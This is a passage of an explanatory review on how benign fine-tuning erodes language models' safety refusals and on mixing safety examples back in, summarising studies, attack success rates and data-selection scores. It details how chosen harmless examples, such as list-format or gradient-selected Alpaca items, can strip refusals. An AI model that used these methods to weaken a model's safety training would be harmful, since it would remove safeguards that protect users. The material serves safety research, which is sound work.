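# Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning to keep a language model's safety training from eroding

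## Safety training, fine-tuning and what it means to mix in safety examples

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions, and to help with the rest. Users often train the model further on their own examples, so that it solves math problems better or answers in a company's house style. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken the refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on ordinary instruction data.

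The simplest remedy is to add safety examples to the new training data. Researchers have mostly studied how many examples are needed and of what kind, when in training to add them, and whether the restored refusals are deep or superficial. Most of these experiments have used open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model), and most have tested whether the model refuses harmful requests. There is much less evidence about the largest commercial models and about aspects of safety other than refusal.

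### Where refusals come from

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer or decline questions. Developers add those behaviors afterwards, in post-training.

Few developers publish what goes into post-training, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by three stages for the "Think" models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers. In preference tuning, it gets two answers to the same request, and training shifts probability toward the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes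 answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter Think model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 4%, come from three safety collections. In the preference stage, about 12,000 of 200,000 examples are for safety. These examples are mixed with the math, code and chat examples and change the same weights, so there is no separate refusal module that someone fine-tuning the model later could leave untouched.

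Safety training now aims at more than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reinforcement-learning score is a helpfulness rating multiplied by a safety rating, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is. A bare refusal scores low because it is unhelpful, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can score well. Most experiments on mixing still use the older pattern of answering harmful requests with refusals.

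### Fine-tuning, forgetting and LoRA

An aligned model is one that has had safety training before a user fine-tunes it. Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that each contain a system prompt (standing instructions to the assistant), a user's message, and the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target answer, given the system prompt and the message. The loss is low when the model would already have written something close to the target. If the data contain only math problems, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests, so a change to the weights that improves the math lowers the loss even if it damages refusals.

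A safety example has the same form. The user's message might ask how to read a neighbor's email without the password. In the target answer, the model would decline, say that this invades the neighbor's privacy, and offer to help the user secure their own account. Many safety datasets also contain harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to get back into one's own locked account, paired with ordinary helpful answers. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used such requests for half of their 10,000 safety examples, to keep the model from refusing a request just because it contains a suspicious word.

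The loss of refusals resembles a much older problem called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network that learns a new task often becomes much worse at earlier ones, because both rely on the same weights and the new training changes them to suit the new task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. This suggests a remedy called replay, which mixes some of the earlier data, or a substitute for it, into the new training. Developers already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, for which the developers mixed the new material with part of Nemotron's original post-training data and with text that the unmodified Nemotron had generated.

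Forgetting may not fully explain why refusals fade. Qi and colleagues also suggested that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, so training on many examples in which the assistant always complies could push the model toward complying with everything. If forgetting is the cause, the best safety examples to mix in should be those closest to the original safety training, whereas almost any clear refusals might work if the cause is constant compliance.

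Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. For example, to change a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA can train one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, then add their product to the original. This means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training less than 1% of a model's parameters is typically enough for large gains at a task, according to Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

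LoRA freezes the original weights, but the model's answers to old requests can still change because it computes with the sum of the old and new matrices. Marek and colleagues observed forgetting under LoRA, and *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports it.

### The mixed objective

Adding safety examples changes the quantity that training reduces. It becomes:

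total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

Each loss is an average over the examples of its kind, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the safety loss relative to the task loss. When both kinds of examples are combined in one dataset, λ depends on the mixing ratio r, the share of safety examples in that dataset. The average loss over the dataset is (1 − r) × task loss + r × safety loss. Dividing by (1 − r) does not move the minimum and gives task loss + λ × safety loss, with λ = r/(1 − r). *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses this form.

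Suppose a user has 5,000 math problems and adds 250 safety examples. Then r is 250/5,250, or 4.8%, and λ, the number of safety examples divided by the number of task examples, is 250/5,000, or 0.05. In a paper, "5% safety data" may mean either figure. The two are nearly equal when the share of safety examples is this small, but with equal numbers of both kinds, r is 50% and λ is 1.

Training draws a small random batch of examples from the mixture, adjusts the weights, and moves on to the next batch. A batch of 16 holds 0.76 safety examples on average, and the chance that it holds none is (5,000/5,250)¹⁶, about 46%. One pass through the data takes about 328 batches, so roughly 150 of them adjust the weights for math alone. The safety examples in the other batches have to undo whatever drift those steps cause.

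Using one batch of new data and one batch of replay data at every step avoids the gaps. Marek and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, which let them choose λ freely; in some runs they set it to 10, two hundred times its value in the example above. This method takes more computation and repeats the safety examples. With replay batches of 16, each of the 250 safety examples would appear 20 times during a single pass through the 5,000 math problems. Two studies can therefore report the same number of safety examples even though the examples have much more influence on training in one than in the other.

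Counting examples also ignores their length. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that solutions in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, average 288 tokens, whereas a short refusal might have 30. If the training software averages the loss over tokens, as much of it does, 250 such refusals mixed with 5,000 solutions account for about 0.5% of the tokens in that average, roughly a tenth of λ.

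### Teaching safety and preserving it

Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data can teach a base model to refuse harmful requests, or it can preserve an aligned model's existing refusals. Discussions of the method often conflate these two purposes.

Alssum and colleagues used 10,000 examples to train base models, including Llama-2-7B, for safety. They then fine-tuned these models on tasks. For a task with 5,000 examples, they used 250 safety examples alongside them.

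The 250 safety examples only had to preserve refusals in an aligned model, which is easier than teaching a base model to refuse. An aligned model already assigns high probability to refusals, so the safety loss starts near its minimum and barely changes the weights until training on the task data makes refusals less likely. In a base model, the safety loss starts high, and the examples have to teach the model to refuse, including for kinds of request that they do not cover. A finding that a few hundred refusals are enough therefore means something different for a model with no safety training than for one already trained on tens of thousands of safety examples.

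When safety examples are mixed in to preserve a model's existing safety training, the safety loss starts low only if the target refusals resemble what the model would have written anyway. Refusals in another model's style start with a higher loss and train the model toward new wording along with the old behavior. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can avoid this by using the original safety data, but a user who downloads an open model usually doesn't have that data. Fang and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose their safety data even when they publish the weights. Of the four models they worked with, only OLMo 2 came with its training data.

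### How the experiments measure safety

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The name is a little misleading, since many tests make the request plainly, without any trick to get around a refusal. A test can produce thousands of answers, so researchers use a judge model to label them. Some judges are classifiers built for the purpose, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Others are general models given written instructions, such as the GPT-4 judge used by Qi and colleagues.

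A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so some studies also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, especially requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, contains 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe requests for contrast.

Rates from different papers can't be compared directly, partly because they measure different things. Qi and colleagues' judge scores each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and their harmfulness rate includes only the 5s. SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, comes with a judge that counts every answer that fulfills the request. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, so a cautious general answer can pass. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran both SORRY-Bench's judge and Llama Guard on the same answers, and the compliance rate from the first was generally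 higher than the harmfulness rate from the second. Results also depended on the choice of requests. One Llama model they fine-tuned on math was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set.

Judges also disagree with one another. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven of them on the same answers and reports an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of about 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers under the same instructions. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of them as full compliance, and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. That test was hard because it concentrated on prompts designed to defeat refusals and included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful.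 Plain requests followed by plain refusals should be easier to label.

A judge can make two equally harmful models look different even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the expected ASR as the true rate of harmful answers times the share of these that the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless answers times the share that it wrongly flags. For example, two models might each answer half of all requests harmfully, and a judge might label 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, that model's measured ASR is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 60%.

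Fine-tuning can produce this kind of error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models trained on multiple-choice questions later answered safety questions with a single letter, and that Llama Guard labeled many of these answers unsafe. This makes an incoherent model look like one that has stopped refusing, which exaggerates the damage to safety training and can make a remedy look better than it is if it only keeps the answers coherent.

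Measured safety also varies by chance. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. The number of attempts per request matters even more. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, a test that allows 392 tries and counts a single harmful answer as a success will record a success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison between such a rate and one based on single tries.

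The most trustworthy figures are therefore differences within one paper between a model fine-tuned with safety examples and the same model fine-tuned without them, tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge. Most of these problems would not explain a fall in ASR from 60% to 5%, but the judge or the seed could easily explain a two-point gap between rival remedies.

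## GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta's guide to its open Llama-2 models recommended fine-tuning them for particular products. That October, Qi and colleagues reported that such fine-tuning weakened the models' refusals. Their study made the problem widely known and included an early test of mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning of an aligned model. Both models are long out of date, and later experiments have found anywhere from no damage to much more than this study did.

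### How the 2023 experiment worked

Qi and colleagues based their test requests on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit in their policies. They collected 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, including malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. They left out medical advice, legal advice and government decisions because the original models already answered most such requests.

The GPT-4 judge read the company's policy, the request, the answer and a set of scoring rules, which reserved a 5 for answers that did everything the user asked. To check the judge, four of the authors scored 400 answers. Their scores agreed well with GPT-4's when split into harmful and harmless at 3 (kappa 0.79), but less well on the full five-point scale (kappa 0.54). The lower figure matters here because the harmfulness rate counts only the 5s, so it depends on telling a 5 from a 4.

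The researchers used three datasets of ordinary instructions. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. The researchers also used 80,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for training language models to answer questions about images. They searched Alpaca and Dolly for sensitive phrases and removed examples that seemed related to safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, so that the remaining data would contain no accidental safety training.

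The researchers then fine-tuned each model for one epoch, a single pass through a dataset. They trained all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights, using Meta's recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the weights. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of epochs.

Each dataset has its own standard system prompt. Qi and colleagues used that prompt in training and when testing both the original and the fine-tuned model, so a change of prompt can't explain the difference between the two. The original model's rates below vary slightly between datasets because the prompts differ.

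| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 fully complied with about 105 of the 330 requests, up from about 18, and Llama-2 with about 53, up from 1. Safety training had weakened considerably, but most answers still scored below 5. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase also rose, from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 0% to 5.2% for Llama-2.

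Safety declined more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and on every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have included few examples from these categories, or that the pretraining text may be the cause. They couldn't check either idea because neither OpenAI nor Meta had published the data.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca also lowered GPT-3.5's score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 8.00 to 6.68 out of 10. This is unsurprising, because Alpaca's answers come from an older model. Qi and colleagues used Alpaca to represent the data a customer might upload, but few customers would keep a model that had become worse overall without gaining a new skill.

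### The effect of training settings

The choice of learning rate and batch size could nearly triple Llama-2's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca. At the recommended learning rate, the harmfulness rate was 16.1% with a batch size of 128 and 23.6% with a batch size of 16. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it was 34.2% with the larger batch size and 46.4% with the smaller one.

Qi and colleagues suggest that high learning rates and small batches make the updates larger and less stable. Small batches also increase the number of updates. One pass through 50,000 examples takes about 390 steps with batches of 128 and about 3,100 with batches of 16. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more updates from that of larger, less stable ones. Later evidence supports the general finding about learning rates better than its details. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples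 Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness climbed to a plateau at rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and recommends a lower rate as a simple precaution. That experiment used small sets of Dolly examples chosen because they do unusual damage to safety.

Batch size also complicates the paper's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. After one pass through Alpaca, Llama-2 had a harmfulness rate of 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% when all the weights were trained, but the two runs used different batch sizes. Full fine-tuning with the LoRA run's batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, so LoRA itself seems to explain little of the difference.

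Both models gave harmful answers less often after five passes through Alpaca than after one. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 31.8% after one pass to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five, while Llama-2's went from 16.1% to 16.7% and then 13.0%. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that the quality of its other answers drops, including the harmful ones.

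### Mixing safety examples into Alpaca

In the same paper, Qi and colleagues tested the remedy on GPT-3.5. They added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca and again trained for one pass. The examples came from a dataset that Bianchi and colleagues had released that year.

| Safety examples added | Share of the mixture | Harmfulness rate | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31.8% | 2.47 |
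| 250 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 2.00 |
| 500 | 1.0% | 19.7% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 22.1% | 1.99 |
| Original model, no fine-tuning | – | 5.5% | 1.29 |

The first 250 examples removed about 38% of the increase that fine-tuning had caused. Adding more examples did not consistently reduce it further. Even with the best of the three mixtures, the model fully complied with more than three times as many requests as the original model did.

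The drop from 31.8% to 21.8% is 33 requests out of 330, more than chance in the choice of requests would easily produce. But the three mixtures can't be ranked. Only 8 requests separate the results for 500 and 1,000 examples, and a rate near 20% measured on 330 requests has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, and the paper reports a single figure for each mixture. The results fit either a plateau or a slow improvement that the test was too small to detect.

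All three mixtures contained few safety examples. Qi and colleagues had earlier removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca, nearly 4% of the dataset, and even the largest mixture added only about half that number. They did not test 5% or 10%. They also did not measure over-refusal in these models, so it is unknown whether the added examples made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### Is imitating refusals too weak?

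Qi and colleagues say they expected the recovery to be incomplete because GPT-3.5 had learned its original behavior partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The added examples only taught it to imitate written refusals, which might not make it as safe as before.

A plausible explanation for this is that reinforcement learning can penalize the particular ways a model starts to comply, because the model produces those answers during training. Imitation raises the probability of one given refusal but doesn't train the model on its own mistakes. The paper doesn't compare the two methods on the same requests with the same amount of training, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

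Later work gives reasons to doubt that imitation was the main limit. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models aligned with supervised examples or preference tuning, which started with an ASR near zero on harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. A model can therefore reach a very low ASR without reinforcement learning, at least when the safety data aren't diluted by 50,000 other examples. Guo and colleagues also found that starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the ASR of fine-tuned models without changing their weights. If a few words can restore that many refusals, the models have kept much of what they need to refuse, and restoring the rest may not require training as elaborate as the original safety training.

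The learning rate may matter too. *AsFT* (2025) compares several defenses and reports that mixing in Bianchi-style safety data works well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmfulness rises quickly outside it. Qi and colleagues could not set the learning rate for GPT-3.5, so they may have tested the mixing at an unfavorable one.

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate example answers. The best support for blaming this method comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that supervised safety training of these models gives inconsistent results and argues for reinforcement learning instead. Only one of the safety datasets it compares, STAR-1, improved safety consistently across categories of harm. The others helped a little or made safety worse. This inconsistency is a weakness of imitation,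 but it also makes a disappointing result with one dataset weak evidence about imitation in general. For GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on Alpaca, the small amount of safety data explains the result at least as well as the training method does, and that explanation is much easier to test.

### Where later studies found the damage

Fraser and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA separately on the filtered Dolly data and an equally large sample of the filtered Alpaca data (14,624 examples each), using five passes and five random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. However, it is unclear which versions of the models they started from. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions, which would have had little safety training to lose.

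They also tested whether the damage comes from fine-tuning itself or from the content of the training data. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B answer all the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less harm than training on the datasets' original answers, and after one pass on the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. So the damage came mostly from learning to answer in a way that was new to the model, rather than from the training method, which used compressed weights and added matrices.

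In 2025, by contrast, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, and the model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original did. The training log mentioned a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added protections to its fine-tuning service or to the finished models. OpenAI doesn't specify the training method, so we can't conclude from this result that GPT-4o-mini is naturally more robust. Still, the 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 don't reliably predict what later OpenAI customers would see.

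Guo and colleagues report that training on only 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from near zero to as high as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. LoRA reduced this early loss of safety, but it protected less as the amount of data grew.

Results also depend on the model and the language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless examples, with Dolly as a seed, and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each version with LoRA. They evaluated 357 models, counting repeated runs and variations in the settings. The table shows the share of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, asked in English, that the three smallest models fulfilled before and after one pass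 through the training data.

| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The same English examples more than doubled compliance with harmful requests in Gemma, barely changed it in Llama and reduced it in Qwen. Qwen had complied with most harmful requests from the start, and after fine-tuning it also complied with fewer harmless ones, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the model rather than made it safer. Part of Gemma's increase came from aggressive fine-tuning settings. When Hawkins and colleagues cut the factor that multiplies LoRA's added matrices from 8 to 2, Gemma's compliance after the English data rose to 44.1% instead of 65.5%.

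Testing only in English can also miss the damage. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when trained and tested in English, but after training on the Portuguese data, it fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Some of that increase may come from the model getting better at Portuguese, since the models usually complied less often in other languages than in English before fine-tuning. Even so, the model became less safe for Portuguese-speaking users. In a smaller check on larger models, Llama-3.1-8B complied more often in English after fine-tuning, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less often.

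All these experiments trained models to imitate written answers. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, instead studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's solutions to math or coding problems. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts and found that this training maintained or improved safety while improving reasoning.

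Their explanation starts from a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. For a given prompt, the ideal solution changes the probability of each way of answering, r, as follows:

new probability of r ∝ old probability of r × exp(success rate of r / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The reweighting makes successful ways of answering more likely, and a smaller β makes this effect stronger. If success is statistically independent of safety, the reweighting does not change the average safety of the answers. If the two are related, the change in safety is limited by how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones.

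The proof assumes that training reaches this ideal solution for every prompt, which ignores the interference between tasks that causes forgetting. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory. However, the supervised models in the comparison, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker, came from other groups that used their own training data, so the comparison varies the data as well as the method. Still, the result fits the finding that models lose little safety when they train on their own answers, since reinforcement learning also uses text that the model wrote.

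### When to stop training

In a June 2026 critique, Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements come from arbitrary experimental choices. Two widely cited methods for protecting safety during LoRA training, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, had been tested with different layers, learning rates, numbers of training passes, harmful questions and judges. They propose choosing the settings by accuracy on the task, as a practitioner would. This isn't possible with Alpaca, which has no standard measure of whether the model has learned what it was supposed to.

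Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers. They tested each model on 1,840 harmful questions after every pass through the training data. Llama Guard judged the answers, and harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. By the fifth pass, when accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smaller Llama was less safe on average. With the settings that gave the highest accuracy on grade-school math, the larger Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9% and the larger Qwen's from 6.8% to 7.0%, while the smaller Qwen's fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

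This seems to contradict Fraser and colleagues, who saw compliance rise or stay high through all five passes. The choice of judge may account for much of the difference. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the small Llama trained on Alpaca for both compliance and harmfulness, its compliance rose overall between the first and fifth passes while the harmfulness of its answers fell. A model can attempt more of the requests and still give less harmful answers, particularly if the quality of its answers is declining.

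The length of training also affects how much credit a remedy deserves. GPT-3.5 had a harmfulness rate of 22.1% after one pass through Alpaca with 1,000 safety examples, and 23.0% after five passes with no safety examples. The first model may have been refusing and the second merely answering badly, which can't be distinguished by counting fully harmful answers. A fair test of mixing would be to train models with and without safety examples until they have learned the task, then compare their refusals and the quality of their other answers.

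## Which harmless training examples weaken refusals

The choice of harmless examples can determine whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, even when the training settings stay the same. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca. After training on 100 random examples, the model fully complied with 13% of harmful requests. After training on 100 examples the researchers had selected beforehand, it complied with 71%, slightly more than after training on 100 openly harmful examples (66%). The selected examples included requests for tips on saving money and staying motivated.

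If a small part of a dataset is responsible for most of the loss in refusals, a user could remove that part instead of adding safety examples. Finding it requires something other than ordinary content filters, because they detect harmful text and these examples contain none.

### Scoring an example before training on it

He and colleagues' first method uses gradients. The gradient of an example's loss, written g, holds one number per weight, which tells how the loss changes as that weight changes. A training step on an example z moves the weights a small distance against g(z). To a first approximation, this also changes the loss on any other example z′:

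fall in loss on z′ ≈ learning rate × g(z) · g(z′)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on z makes the answer in z′ more likely. So if z′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer, training on a harmless example z with a large positive dot product pushes the model toward compliance, whatever z is about.

Ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful ones worked badly. On Dolly, the 100 highest-ranked examples led to an ASR of 4.9% and the 100 lowest-ranked to 47.9%, the reverse of what the method predicts. The ranking improved when He and colleagues also used refusals of the same harmful requests:

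score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g_harm is the average gradient for the compliant answers and g_safe is the average for the refusals. A compliant answer and a refusal share a topic and a language, so the subtraction probably cancels much of what they have in common and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. The researchers computed gradients only for the first ten tokens of each answer, which are usually enough to tell whether the model is refusing.

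The second method compares hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. He and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of each answer and looked for harmless examples whose states pointed in nearly the same direction as those of harmful examples. This takes much less computation than the first method. The table shows the average ASR on AdvBench over five training runs, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

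| 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest hidden-state similarity | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8% | 17.5% |

Selecting examples by their gradients was more reliable than selecting them by hidden states. On GSM8K's math problems, the hidden-state ranking was backwards, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.3% after training on the top 100 examples and 47.3% after training on the bottom 100. The examples selected with Llama-2-7B also weakened refusals in newer models more than random examples did, though by a smaller margin. For Llama-3-8B, the ASR was 57.0% with the hidden-state selection and 25.9% with random examples.

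Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, built a score on the idea that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and averaged the model's hidden states over the tokens of each answer. Subtracting the average for refusals from the average for compliant answers gives a "compliance direction", v. They score a training example by how far its answer lies along v from the answer the model would have given by itself:

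score = (hidden state for the training answer − hidden state for the model's own answer) · v

An example scores zero by this formula if the model wrote the answer itself. That fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that models lose little safety when they train on their own answers. In practice, Zhang and colleagues save time by using the hidden state at the end of the request in place of the model's own answer. Scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples took them half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with three and a half hours for He and colleagues' gradient method.

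The score separated examples well. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.75% on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised it to 36.75%. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised it to 63.75%, while the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones lowered it to 1.5%. That last figure may overstate the method's benefit, because low-scoring examples tend to have short answers, and a model trained on them may write too little for Llama Guard, the judge in this study, to classify as harmful.

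Zhang and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests still formed separate groups, but the states for harmful requests had moved toward compliance. They conclude that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but has become more likely to comply with them. This supports the compliance explanation that Qi and colleagues had suggested alongside forgetting. However, the evidence is correlational. The separate groups show that the information is still present in the model, but the model may not use it when it answers.

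### Lists, math and open questions

In one set of 100 examples that He and colleagues' methods selected from Alpaca, 45 asked for a list, and in another, 32 were math or unit-conversion questions. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples led to an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.4%, and 100 random math examples led to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random Alpaca examples of all kinds. When the researchers kept those random Alpaca examples but rewrote the answers as lists, the ASR rose to 55.5%. Since the subject matter stayed the same, the format must have caused most of that increase.

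He et al. suggest that these examples weaken refusals by changing how the model's responses begin. A refusal typically starts with an apology, but training on lists makes the model more likely to start its response to any request with a number. Once it has started a list, it tends to continue it. This fits measurements by Zhang et al., who found that after training on high-scoring examples, the model's output probabilities for harmful requests had changed most at the first few tokens.

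Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that harmless examples weaken refusals when they are similar to one another. They sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by hidden state and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from one group. The model then gave harmful answers to 56.3% of requests, compared with 40.7% after training on the examples most similar to harmful ones. They think a model trained on only one kind of example overfits to it and loses its earlier training. But the group they chose consisted of list requests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity among examples from the effect of lists.

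The pattern differs in other datasets. In Dolly, the examples that Zhang and colleagues scored highest were mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers. Classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage scored low. One of the high-scoring answers told a child how to fake a fever and skip school. Some of the damage blamed on harmless data may therefore come from mildly bad advice that keyword filters miss.

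*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a large public collection for post-training. Its filter more often flagged direct tasks, such as writing a simple Python function, and math solutions in which a piece of code had failed to run. But it flagged only 8% to 19% of each of the three main math sets, compared with 20% of the whole collection. Flagged examples were clearly shorter than the rest in 6 of the 11 largest subsets, whereas in Dolly, long answers scored high. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive because they did not train models on each type of example separately.

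The evidence is strongest for lists, because He and colleagues changed the format while keeping the subject matter the same. Whether other features signal a risky example seems to depend on the dataset and the score, so a user can't reliably find the risky examples by reading the data.

### Overlap with the original safety training

The same task data may damage one model more than another because their safety training differed. To test this, Hsiung and colleagues did the safety training themselves, training the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 chat examples mixed with refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written for 7,774 harmful prompts. Some models got all the refusals. Others got only the 5,000 most similar to the later task data, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000, with similarity measured by hidden state. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of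 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

They also repeated the fine-tuning with safety examples making up 3% of the data. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning, measured on 300 requests from Qi and colleagues' set. Before fine-tuning, this share was between 3% and 7% for all these models.

| Refusals in the safety training | Alpaca | Alpaca with 3% safety examples | SAMSum | SAMSum with 3% safety examples |
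|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar to the task | 44.7% | 27.7% | 39.0% | 4.3% |
| 5,000 random | 41.3% | 23.0% | 36.7% | 3.3% |
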